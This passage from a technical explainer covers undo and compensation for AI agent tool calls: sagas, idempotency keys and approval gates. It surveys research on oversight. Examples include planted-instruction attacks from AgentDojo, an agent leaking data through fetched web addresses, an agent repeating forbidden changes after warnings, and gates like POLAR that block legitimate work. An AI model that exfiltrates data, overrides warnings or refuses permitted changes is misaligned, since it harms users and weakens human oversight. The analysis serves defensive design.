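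These differences would affect how often an agent has to ask permission. If a company required approval for R2 and above, using hints instead of the registry would add an approval requirement for 41 tools and remove it for 20.

The 24.5% measures how often the hints differ from the registry's labels, not how often the hints are wrong. Either could be wrong, since the labels are drafts and Sufi's own ratings matched only about half of the labels reviewed. Some differences may also come from developers who left a hint out. A tool that only reads but lacks `readOnlyHint` gets the default values, which put it in R4.

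The comparison does show that the hints lose information. The mapping can't distinguish between the 154 tools in the last column, which the registry spreads over all five classes. Correcting the registry would move some tools between rows, but a client with only the hints still couldn't distinguish a booking it can cancel for a fee from an email it can't recall. A better mapping wouldn't solve this either, because if it assigned some combination of hints to R2, every tool with that combination would count as compensable. For `delete_customer`, the current mapping gives R3 to both kinds of deletion, which is too pessimistic for one and too optimistic for the other.

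### When information is missing

An agent will often encounter poorly described tools, so the software around it needs rules for what to assume about them. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier uses a tool's registry record if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the tool's hints if the server is trusted. If it has neither a record nor trusted hints, it treats the tool as irreversible.

This rule will sometimes be annoying. If the shop installs a new tool for looking up postcodes, the agent may have to ask before using it until someone writes a record. But answering takes only a few seconds, and being asked gives the shop a reason to write the record. If the agent instead assumed that an unknown tool was reversible, the shop could lose its customer database.

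Many servers leave out MCP's hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, so a developer shouldn't rely on those defaults for protection.

If the save behind a claim of exact undo fails, the other fallback rule cancels the claim and returns the call to its original class. A company making such a claim must declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps it, and the software must log a reference to each saved copy. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, the saved copy was unavailable in 12 test cases. In all 12, the call returned to class R4 and the system withheld the edit.

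A saved copy also supports a claim of reversibility only for what it contains. If one call changes a file and makes a payment, a copy of the file doesn't make the payment reversible.

The contract should specify whether, after a failed save, the tool refuses to run or continues as an irreversible action, with whatever approval that requires. `delete_customer` refuses, because deleting a customer can nearly always wait until someone has freed some disk space. A tool that shuts down an overheating machine should probably continue.

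### Wording the contract for the model and the software

The model and the software around it need the same facts in different forms. The model has to decide whether to call the tool and what to do afterwards, so the description should use short, literal sentences:

> This tool moves a customer to the trash and cancels their scheduled emails. For 30 days, calling restore_customer with the undo_handle from the result restores the customer, but the emails stay cancelled. If permanent is true, it erases the customer, and nobody can undo it.

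A description such as "Safely removes a customer (reversible)" is shorter but much less useful. It omits which tool to call to undo the deletion and by when, and "safely" might encourage the model to delete a customer when it should have asked first. MCP's guidance on handles similarly recommends stating in the description how long they last, so the model can see this before deciding.

Software needs separate fields with fixed values because it can't reliably extract a deadline from a sentence. The result should give the expiry as a date and time with a time zone, since "30 days" leaves it unclear when the period starts. A tool can publish an *output schema* describing the form of its results. The server must then return results that match it, and the client can check that they include the handle and the expiry time.

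The name of the inverse needs its own field too. When a client combines tools from several servers, it may add a prefix to their names to keep them distinct, so `restore_customer` might become `shop.restore_customer`. Software can make the same change to a field that contains only a tool's name, but it may miss a name inside a sentence.

Both the model and the harness should get the handle. MCP recommends that tools repeat a structured result as text, which helps when a client passes only text to the model. The harness should also save the handle in its log. If a staff member rewinds the conversation to before the deletion, the handle disappears from the model's context, and the log may be the only place to find it.

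If the contract is kept in two versions, they can disagree. If the shop shortens the window to 7 days and updates only the structured field, the model will keep telling people they have a month. Generating the description and the fields from one file avoids this. Clients can still hold an old copy for a while, because MCP lets them reuse a tool list for a period the server sets (five minutes in the specification's example). If the description and a result give different deadlines, the agent should use the one in the result, since the server calculated it for that deletion.

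## Undoing several steps, and undoing after others have made changes

A contract like the one for `delete_customer` covers a single call. Most tasks take several calls, often to different companies, and a failure partway through leaves only some of them done. Other people and agents also keep working, so by the time an undo runs, there may be newer changes that it should leave alone.

### Running a saga

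In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a way to undo a series of committed steps without holding one long database transaction open. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Divide the task into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which commits as soon as it succeeds.
2. When a step Ti succeeds, save its compensation Ci, which is a compensating inverse for that step.
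3. If a step Tj fails, run the saved compensations in reverse order, from Cj−1 back to C1.
4. If every step succeeds, discard the compensations.

As with CoAgent's saved copies, an agent's software should usually postpone the last step until the undo windows close.

Steps are undone in reverse order because later steps tend to build on earlier ones. In Colombo and Pace's example, an online bookshop takes books out of stock, then packs them and charges the customer at the same time, then arranges a courier. If it can't get a courier, it refunds the customer and unpacks the books, in either order, and only then adds the books back to its stock. If it updated the stock count before unpacking, it might sell a book that was still packed in another customer's parcel.

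Suppose a travel agency's agent sells a customer a trip for $750. The prices and cancellation fees are illustrative, and the card fee uses Stripe's standard rate.

| Step | Action | Compensation | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Buy a $400 flight | Cancel the flight | $50 fee |
| T2 | Book a $300 hotel room | Cancel the room | $30 fee |
| T3 | Charge the customer $750 | Refund the customer | $22.05 card fee |
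| T4 | Email the customer a confirmation | None | What the customer has read |

If the bank declines the card at T3, the agent cancels the room and then the flight. The agency has paid $700 and gets $620 back, so the residue is $80. If the trip falls through after the charge but before the email, the agent also refunds the customer, and the residue rises to $102.05.

The email goes last because it has no inverse. If the agent sent it before charging the card and the charge then failed, the customer would have a confirmation for a trip the agency was about to cancel. A correction might reach them only after they had told their employer they would be away.

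The agency can save money by changing the other steps too. If the agent places a hold on the card before booking anything, a declined card costs the agency nothing, and the agent can void the hold for free if a booking fails. The agent charges the card once it has both bookings.

The best order for booking the flight and the hotel depends on how often each booking fails and what it costs to cancel. Suppose flight bookings fail 5% of the time and hotel bookings 2%. Booking the hotel first costs an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × $30 = $1.47 per trip in cancellation fees. Booking the flight first costs 0.95 × 0.02 × $50 = $0.95, so it is cheaper even though flights cost more to cancel.

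Undoing everything may also be the wrong response. Colombo and Pace distinguish *backward recovery*, which returns to an earlier state, from *forward recovery*, which fixes the problem and continues. When a bank declines a customer's card, asking for another card is forward recovery, and it saves the agency $80 if the second card works.

### What others do before the undo

Because each step of a saga commits immediately, other people can see and act on the results before the saga finishes. While the agent holds the hotel's last room, the hotel turns other travellers away. Cancelling the booking frees the room, but those travellers may have gone elsewhere.

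*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 paper by Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, gives a test for whether an action has been fully undone after others have used its results. In this test, *T* is the mistaken action, *C* is its compensation, and *D* is the work that others did after reading what *T* wrote. The compensation is *sound* if running *T*, *D* and *C* gives the same result as running only *D* from the same starting state, which means that *C* has removed all the direct and indirect effects of *T*.

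Suppose a warehouse has 10 units of a product. An agent adds 2 by mistake, making the count 12, and a colleague then adds 5, making it 17. The undo subtracts 2, leaving 15. The count would also be 15 without the mistake, so the compensation is sound.

This works because adding 5 and subtracting 2 *commute*, meaning they give the same result in either order. The result is therefore the same as if the undo had cancelled the mistake before the colleague did anything. The paper proves that compensation is sound whenever every operation in *D* commutes with every operation in *C*.

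Its example of unsound compensation is a 100-seat flight with 95 seats taken. The airline also keeps a count of rejected requests, currently 10.

| Event | Seats taken | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| The agent reserves 5 seats by mistake | 100 | 10 |
| Another customer asks for 3 seats | 100 | 11 |
| The agent cancels its 5 seats | 95 | 11 |
| Result if the agent had done nothing | 98 | 10 |

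The order of the two operations matters here. If the cancellation had come before the other customer's request, the airline would have accepted that request. The undo restores the number of seats taken but doesn't give the other customer their seats. With plenty of empty seats, the two operations would have commuted, meaning that either order would have given the same result.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz still consider this outcome acceptable, since the agent's reservation is gone and the airline's records are consistent. An airline could also offer the freed seats to people on a waiting list as part of the cancellation. A compensation can therefore do more than reverse the original action, if the designer knows who might have lost out.

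Where possible, tools should save an inverse as a change rather than a value. "Subtract 2 from the count" preserves the colleague's 5 units, while "set the count to 10" erases them. A change of address can't be undone this way because addresses have no equivalent of subtraction. Restoring the old address doesn't commute with anyone else's update, so the tool has to check for later changes first.

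### Undoing an edit after a colleague's edit

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restores the whole file from a copy saved before the edit. The second, called a *guard*, restores that copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a *three-way merge*, starts from the agent's version and applies both a colleague's later changes and the changes needed to undo the agent's edit, as long as the two sets don't overlap.

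They ran each method on four small files, which differed in their character sets and line endings. All four gave the same results:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
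| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Restoring the whole file would pass a test that only compared the result with the original, so a useful test must also check that later legitimate changes have survived. When the guard or the merge leaves the file unchanged, it protects the colleague's work but the agent's mistake remains, so a person has to decide what the file should contain.

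A merge can also produce a file that makes no sense. Suppose an agent adds a paragraph about a discount, and a colleague writes "this discount ends on Friday" in the next paragraph. A merge that undoes the agent's edit can remove the first paragraph and leave the colleague's sentence referring to nothing. Someone should read the merged text if the file is important.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with Git and SQLite. Git users often undo the latest commit with a soft reset to `HEAD~1`, which means "one commit before the current one". When a contributor had made a commit after the agent's, this command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. The contributor's file stayed on disk. A guard that checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the reset.

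In SQLite, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to its exact original state, but erased that row. When a guard was in place, it again blocked the drop.

Undoing an update to a row worked better. Waghmare and Sufi used an update that restores the old value only if the row still contains the agent's value. For the shop's address, this could be:

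```sql
UPDATE customers
SET address = '12 Oak Street'
WHERE id = 1042 AND address = '9 Elm Road';
```

This restored the agent's row even when somebody had edited another row. When somebody had changed the same row, the command matched no rows and left the newer value in place. The tool should report that as a conflict, because the database won't raise an error.

Checking the address and writing it in one command also prevents anyone from changing it between the check and the write. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test overlapping changes, since each change in their experiments finished before the next began. The check can still miss a change that was later reversed. If a customer moves away from Elm Road and back again, the address matches even though the customer has deliberately confirmed it. Comparing version numbers, as in the earlier health-record example, would detect these changes.

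### Recording the steps and what depends on them

Running a saga requires an accurate record of what the agent has done. Models can lose track of details in long conversations, so their context is a poor place to keep this record. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system for teams of LLM agents that stores it outside the models' context. The system records each operation's inputs, outputs and status, along with its compensating action and the information needed to run that action.

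SagaLLM also records which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions. If a flight falls through, the software uses these records to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings for the same trip. A plain saga would cancel everything done since the task began, including bookings that were still useful.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems such as organizing a Thanksgiving dinner and replanning a wedding guest's errands after a traffic alert. They report that it kept to the constraints better than standalone models, particularly after disruptions. These tests are weak evidence of how reliably it could cancel real bookings. Lyu and colleagues also object that SagaLLM has no mechanism to ensure correct results when several agents change the same data at once.

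TaskVM, the system described in *Task-State Governance*, also plans its rollbacks from a record of completed actions. The paper compares it with two other agents that operate apps through their screens, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials that required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in 4 of 6, and the other agents succeeded in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5.

The other agents had no restore operation, so this comparison mainly shows that having one helps. Six trials are also too few to estimate reliably how often TaskVM's restore operation works. Across all 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, while the other two agents did so in 18 and 17. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the first of these agents and about three times as long as the second.

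When a user interrupts an agent to change its instructions, the model may already be working out its next action from the old ones. TaskVM also numbers each version of the instructions and discards any action proposed under an earlier version. Without this, an agent could repeat a mistake moments after the user had undone it.

### Holding back effects until they are safe

A saga repairs effects after they have happened. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that delays some of them instead. Developers write a small adapter for each tool, which tells Atomix what data a call touches and how to treat its effects:

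- Reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, run immediately, and Atomix saves a compensation.
- Actions that can wait, such as writing a local file, run only when the whole task commits.
- Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, also wait for the commit. Until then, the agent gets a reply saying that the email is in a queue.

When the agent has made all its calls, Atomix closes the list of effects. It commits only once no earlier task can still change the same data, and it starts again if something the agent read is out of date. If the task fails, Atomix discards the waiting actions and compensates for those already run.

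For the trip, the agent can reserve the flight and hotel immediately while Atomix holds the confirmation email. If the flight reservation fails, the customer never receives the email. The airline and hotel still see the reservations before the commit, so other travellers can still find the hotel full.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with workflows that included an email and then failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or outdated information. Atomix sent none of the 500 emails that should not have gone out, while a saga sent 400 and restoring a checkpoint and retrying sent 200. All three methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out.

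Two older techniques also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's result depends on developers labelling the tools correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.

They also tested recovery on simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1, making 30% of tool calls go wrong. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished compensations. Restoring a checkpoint and trying again completed 16 by the same measure, and the other methods, including a saga, completed at most 2. Real services fail much less often than this. At a 10% fault rate, the gap between Atomix and the saga was smaller, with Atomix completing 73% of the tasks and the saga 37%.

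Atomix cannot guarantee that if one irreversible action succeeds, another will too. If a task ends by emailing a customer and wiring money to a supplier, the email may go out and the transfer then fail. Atomix retries the transfer a limited number of times, then reports to an operator which action succeeded. Doing better would require the email and payment services to share a way to prepare both actions before completing either, which ordinary services don't offer.

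### Putting agents in order

Two agents can leave a system in a bad state even if neither makes a mistake. Lyu and colleagues give an example from Kubernetes. One agent looks for services running a faulty software version and repairs them. Another sets up a trial copy of one of these services for a later release. The second agent reads the faulty version before the repair and creates its copy after the first agent has finished looking, so the copy still runs the faulty software even though both agents report success.

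Their system, CoAgent, lets the agents run at the same time but gives them a fixed order when they start, and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change affects its work. In the example, the second agent learns about the repair and corrects its copy with a single command.

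CoAgent uses inverses when changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a later-ranked agent adds a paragraph to a document, and an earlier-ranked agent then makes a change that should have come first. CoAgent removes the paragraph, makes the other agent's change and puts the paragraph back. If the later-ranked agent had replaced the whole document, CoAgent would leave the replacement in place, since it would have overwritten the other change anyway.

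CoAgent cannot undo an irreversible action to correct the order, so it holds the action until every earlier-ranked agent has committed. This adds some delay, but only for tools such as email and payments.

Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote a conflicting task for each. They ran every pair ten times under each of five methods:

| Method | Speed compared with running one after another | Main problem |
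|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1× | Slow |
| Together, without coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of runs ended correctly |
| Locking data that an agent has read or changed | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Restarting an agent when a conflict appears | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | An agent misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 runs |

A deadlock occurs when each agent is waiting for data that the other has locked. Agents are prone to this because they read a lot of data before they start and then take minutes to decide what to do. Restarting an agent repeats that reading and deciding. It used 83% more tokens than running the agents one after another, compared with 15% more for CoAgent.

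These are good results for CoAgent, but the task pairs were designed to conflict, and most real pairs probably won't. The experiments also used only two agents at a time. CoAgent can order only the calls that pass through it, so it would not detect a staff member editing the same record through a website, and tools still need guards against changes like that.

### Retrying without doing it twice

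A saga assumes that a failed step changed nothing. When a connection drops before the reply arrives, as in the earlier deletion example, the agent can't tell whether the step took effect. Retrying a card charge could take the money twice, while giving up and compensating could refund a payment that never happened.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured how agents built on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, cope with lost replies in 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription. Each trial paired a normal run with one in which a tool made its change but the reply was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In trials where they completed the normal run, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time after a lost reply. Simply retrying produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials.

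The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, like the reusable reference number suggested earlier for refunds. The server stores the key with the action's result. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of repeating the action.

Keys reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that supported them. Those three produced no duplicates, and every agent that could do the task recovered. The success rate for wire transfers rose from 65% to 100%. Three other workflows produced no duplicates even without keys, because they overwrote a value or the database rejected a second copy. A designer should therefore check that a service supports keys, since a key has no effect if the service ignores it.

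The key also has to stay the same when the agent retries. *ACRFence* found that an LLM agent may make the same request differently the second time, so a key calculated from the arguments can change. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each intended action and save it before making the call.

Another approach is to log completed changes. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, which does this for agents that write short programs to call tools. If a program fails halfway and the agent repairs it, ToolPro runs the new version from the start but returns the logged result for any change that has already succeeded, rather than making it again.

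An agent can't tell from its own log what happened to a call whose reply never arrived. Sah and colleagues tested a restricted version of EvoUndo that kept such a log but couldn't query the outside service. It produced duplicates in 51.7% of trials, hardly better than plain retrying. If a service doesn't support keys, the agent should look for the payment or booking before trying again. The payment tool can make this search easier by attaching the agency's own trip number to every charge.

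Keys also protect only one call at a time. In Sah and colleagues' further tests, neither retries nor keys worked well when an operation that made several changes failed partway through. The agent then needs to know which changes were made, and either finish the rest or compensate for those already made.

### When a compensation fails

Suppose the bank declines the customer's card and the hotel's booking system is down when the agent tries to cancel the room. The agency now has a booking it doesn't want and can't yet cancel.

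Korth, Levy and Silberschatz say that a compensation must finish once it has begun. If the software crashes partway through, it should resume the compensation after restarting, so it has to save its plan, including the idempotency key for each call, before the compensation begins. Otherwise, a crash in the middle of a refund could lead to a second refund.

Retrying makes sense for a temporary fault, such as an unavailable server, if the software waits longer after each attempt. It won't help if the cancellation period has ended or the agent lacks permission. The undo contract's error codes should let the software distinguish these cases, and the undo window limits how long it can keep trying. If the hotel charges the full $300 after 6 p.m., the agency should involve a person well before then.

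In the meantime, the software should run any compensations that don't depend on the failed one. The agent can cancel the flight while the hotel's system is down, since neither booking depends on the other. Colombo and Pace's bookshop, by contrast, should not add the books back to its stock until someone has unpacked them.

When retrying fails, Colombo and Pace's example notifies a human operator. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise have Atomix report anything that it couldn't undo, and distinguish an irreversible action that has already happened from a compensation that failed. For the trip, a useful message might be:

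> The card payment for trip 88 failed. We cancelled the flight for a $50 fee. Hotel booking H-4417 is still active because the hotel's system is not responding. The hotel will charge the full $300 unless you phone to cancel before 6 p.m. today. Automatic retries have stopped.

The last sentence keeps the software and the operator from working on the same booking at once. If the operator can't reach the hotel in time, the agency loses $350 instead of $80, and it may do better to sell the room to someone else.

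## Deciding which actions an agent may take without asking

A company can also check an agent's tool call before it runs. This check, called a *gate*, allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval. The company has to choose which calls need approval, because reviewing every call leaves people doing much of the agent's work, and reviewing none lets every mistake through. Knowing which calls are reversible helps the company choose.

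### From undo classes to a policy

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each of their five undo classes. The examples here are from the online shop.

| Class | Policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Run | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | Run, then notify someone | Change an address after saving the old one |
| R2, compensable | Ask, unless the call fits a budget approved in advance | Charge a card, when a refund would cost the shop its fee |
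| R3, hard to recover | Ask every time | Change a colleague's access to the shop's systems |
| R4, irreversible | Never run without a person's explicit authorization | Erase a customer's record |

For R4, the shop still has to choose between asking and refusing. It can refuse calls the agent never needs, such as wiping the order database, and ask about those it does need. The software that Waghmare and Sufi released has a simpler default, which asks about R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the client's existing permissions.

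The notification for R1 matters because someone must learn of a mistake in time to undo it. A useful notification gives the old value, the new value and the deadline for undoing the change. If the deadline is a week away, one summary a day is enough.

The system for responding to cyberattacks in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) uses a coarser policy. It can isolate an email or end a login session by itself, but needs a person's authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential. For every action it proposes, it must also write a reversal script that an analyst can run with one click.

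Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that an agent that asked only before irreversible calls would rarely need to ask. Anthropic's model Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and the share would be much higher for an agent that mainly emails customers. The estimate is also uncertain because Claude saw each call without the rest of the session.

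The same study found that people who use Anthropic's coding agent a lot move towards letting it act first and checking afterwards. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

### Severity and authority

The undo class doesn't measure how much harm an action does before someone undoes it. Suppose the shop's agent charges the wrong customer $900, and the customer's rent payment bounces while the refund is on its way. The refund returns the $900 but doesn't pay the landlord's late fee. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say their classes don't replace judgments of severity or authorization.

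An action may also be unauthorized even if it needs no undo. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, only 12 let the assistant read private messages. The policy above would have allowed this without asking, because reading changes nothing.

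The gate should therefore check all three and apply the strictest result. It might let the agent charge $20 for an order, require approval for a $900 charge because of its size, and block a charge no customer requested, even though the shop could refund all of them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that checking an agent's authority to make a call can require more information than the call itself contains. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to an outside accountant looks routine unless the agent has just copied everyone's home addresses into it. The gate needs a record of the agent's earlier actions in the session to detect this.

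### What undo is worth

A rough calculation shows how undo can change the decision to ask. Suppose that 2% of the agent's actions of some kind are mistakes, and that a mistake costs $500 if it stands. Undoing one costs $5, and staff catch 90% of mistakes within the undo window. The expected cost per action is:

- Without undo: 0.02 × $500 = $10
- With undo: 0.02 × (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $500) = $1.09

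Suppose the reviewer catches every error, is paid $40 an hour, and spends three minutes on each request, so asking costs $2. If the agent acts without asking, the cost is $10 when there is no undo and $1.09 when there is, so the shop should require the agent to ask only when there is no undo.

The result depends heavily on how many mistakes staff catch in time:

| Mistakes caught within the window | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
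|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.10 | Act |
| 95% | $0.60 | Act |
| 90% | $1.09 | Act |
| 80% | $2.08 | Ask |
| 50% | $5.05 | Ask |
| 0% | $10.00 | Ask |

The two choices cost the same at a detection rate of about 81%. Raising detection from 90% to 95% saves 49 cents per action, while making the undo free saves only 9 cents. A shop with a working undo should therefore usually spend any additional money on noticing mistakes sooner.

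The calculation also assumes that the undo always works, that looking for mistakes is free, and that a mistake does no harm before someone undoes it. If each mistake did $60 of harm first, the expected cost of acting would be $2.17, and asking would again be cheaper. Having someone spend a minute checking each action afterwards would add 67 cents. Expected cost is also a better guide for a business with many small losses than for one that a single loss could bankrupt.

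Real reviewers miss some errors. In Yan's study, people who approved each action separately blocked only 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of those approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss a wrong address. But if the shop's reviewer caught 60% of errors, and staff could still undo the rest at the usual rate, asking would cost $2.44 in total. Acting without asking would then be cheaper whenever staff caught more than about 67% of mistakes.

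Reviewers may also get worse as requests pile up. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who handles 25 requests reliably and then becomes steadily less careful. The simulation used 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while the safest policy sent 64% of all actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people, so the numbers are only illustrative. If the pattern is right, a needless request costs more than $2, because it also makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next real mistake.

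Letting users write the rules may not reduce approval requests by much. Another group in Yan's study set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. These users then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions the assistant asked about. A company also shouldn't let an action run unattended just because people always approve it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

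The agent could instead decide for itself when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that it should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). Without undo, the shop's threshold is 1 − $2/$500 = 99.6%, so an agent that is right 98% of the time should ask. With undo, an error costs $54.50 on average, so the threshold falls to 96.3% and the same agent should act without asking.

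This rule works only if the agent knows how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning helped, and with both, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Newer models may estimate their accuracy better, but the shop's own record of past mistakes is a safer source for the error rate.

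### POLAR: refusing calls without an inverse

POLAR, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, refuses any call that it finds no good way to undo. Someone who knows the service first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five kinds of relation:

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | The author's confidence in the relation, up to 1 |
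| The same tool can reverse it if some condition holds | The author's confidence if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action affects someone outside the system | 0 |

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR works backwards through the proposed calls, looking for an inverse of each. It checks any conditions against the current database and combines the inverses into a sequence. The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. If that score is below 0.80, or POLAR finds no complete sequence, it replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

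Suppose an agent proposes two changes. One has an inverse that scores 0.99. The other has only a compensation, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The sequence also scores 0.76, so POLAR rejects it. If the loss were 0.1, the sequence would score 0.855 and pass.

POLAR uses the score of the weakest step, so several steps with easy inverses can't offset one irreversible action. But it doesn't add up small losses across steps, so ten steps that each score 0.81 pass as easily as one. POLAR also doesn't check the written relations by running the inverses or simulating their results.

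Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three domains of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Each model attempted 150 runs per domain with and without POLAR. The table shows how POLAR changed the reward, which is the share of runs that passed, excluding runs that ended in technical errors.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
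| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four models earned more reward on airline tasks, but five earned less on retail tasks, and the two strongest models earned less on both. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs, Llama's retail gain disappeared, and Gemini's airline gain was small enough to be due to chance.

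### Why a higher reward doesn't mean less harm

An agent can earn reward on this benchmark by doing nothing. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) explains that the airline reward depends on the final state of the database and on whether the agent told the customer what it should. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that the correct outcome in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to change nothing. A gate that blocks every change would keep a weak agent from failing many of these tasks.

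*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) measured this effect on an earlier version of the benchmark. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The four models that gained on airline tasks with POLAR had passed only 28% to 37% of them without it, so they might have done about as well by doing nothing. Retail customers usually want something changed, but POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because its relations counted them as affecting outsiders.

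Kang and colleagues' tests support this explanation. None of the airline tools has an exact inverse, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a reservation with a new number. A version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses therefore blocked nearly every change, and it raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that searching for inverses helped more than simply blocking changes.

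The reward is also the same for harmless and harmful failures, such as giving up and cancelling the wrong flight. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of web agents, where stopping and leaking a user's credit card both score zero. Nobody labelled POLAR's 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of harmful actions it prevented is unknown.

Counting wrongful changes gets closer to measuring harm. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested a gate that enforces an airline's written rules, such as who may cancel a ticket. With Qwen3-235B, the gate reduced the share of conversations with a change not in the reference solution from 54% to 35% and raised the share of tasks passed from 39% to 54%. It made little difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke the rules and more often got details wrong, such as choosing the wrong flight.

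That gate checks whether the agent has authority to act rather than whether the action is reversible, so its success isn't evidence for POLAR. In another version tested in the study, the gate warned the agent once and allowed the same call if the agent repeated it. Qwen3-235B then made eight forbidden changes despite the warnings, compared with none when the gate refused outright.

### Replaying recorded runs

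Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes as a gate by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. These include the 1,209 harmless runs mentioned earlier. The other 949 came from the AgentDojo benchmark and had hostile instructions planted in material the agent would read, such as emails. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

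Their gate keeps track of the session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared it with simpler rules by counting how often each would have asked for approval:

| Rule | Attack actions covered, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
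| Ask about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session gate, with web pages as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session gate, with saved copies of private files | 29 | 1,903 |

The session gate covered all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the read/write rule. The whole gain comes from not treating web fetches as ordinary reading, since an agent can leak data by putting it in the address of a page it fetches. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetching as ordinary reading, the gate covered only 18 actions, the same as the read/write rule. All 11 extra actions came from one group of tasks, set in a simulated Slack workspace.

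The classes did not reduce the number of approvals. The session gate produced nine more approval requests than the read/write rule, and saving copies of files removed only one request from the harmless runs. Few calls could benefit, because only 15 of the 59 additions to files in the recordings qualified for a saved copy. The replay added no new inverses for the other tools, so it doesn't estimate how many approvals a company could avoid by adding them.

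An attack action counts as covered if the gate would have required a reviewer's approval for it. A tired reviewer might still have approved it, and an agent that was refused might have tried something else.

### When no inverse exists

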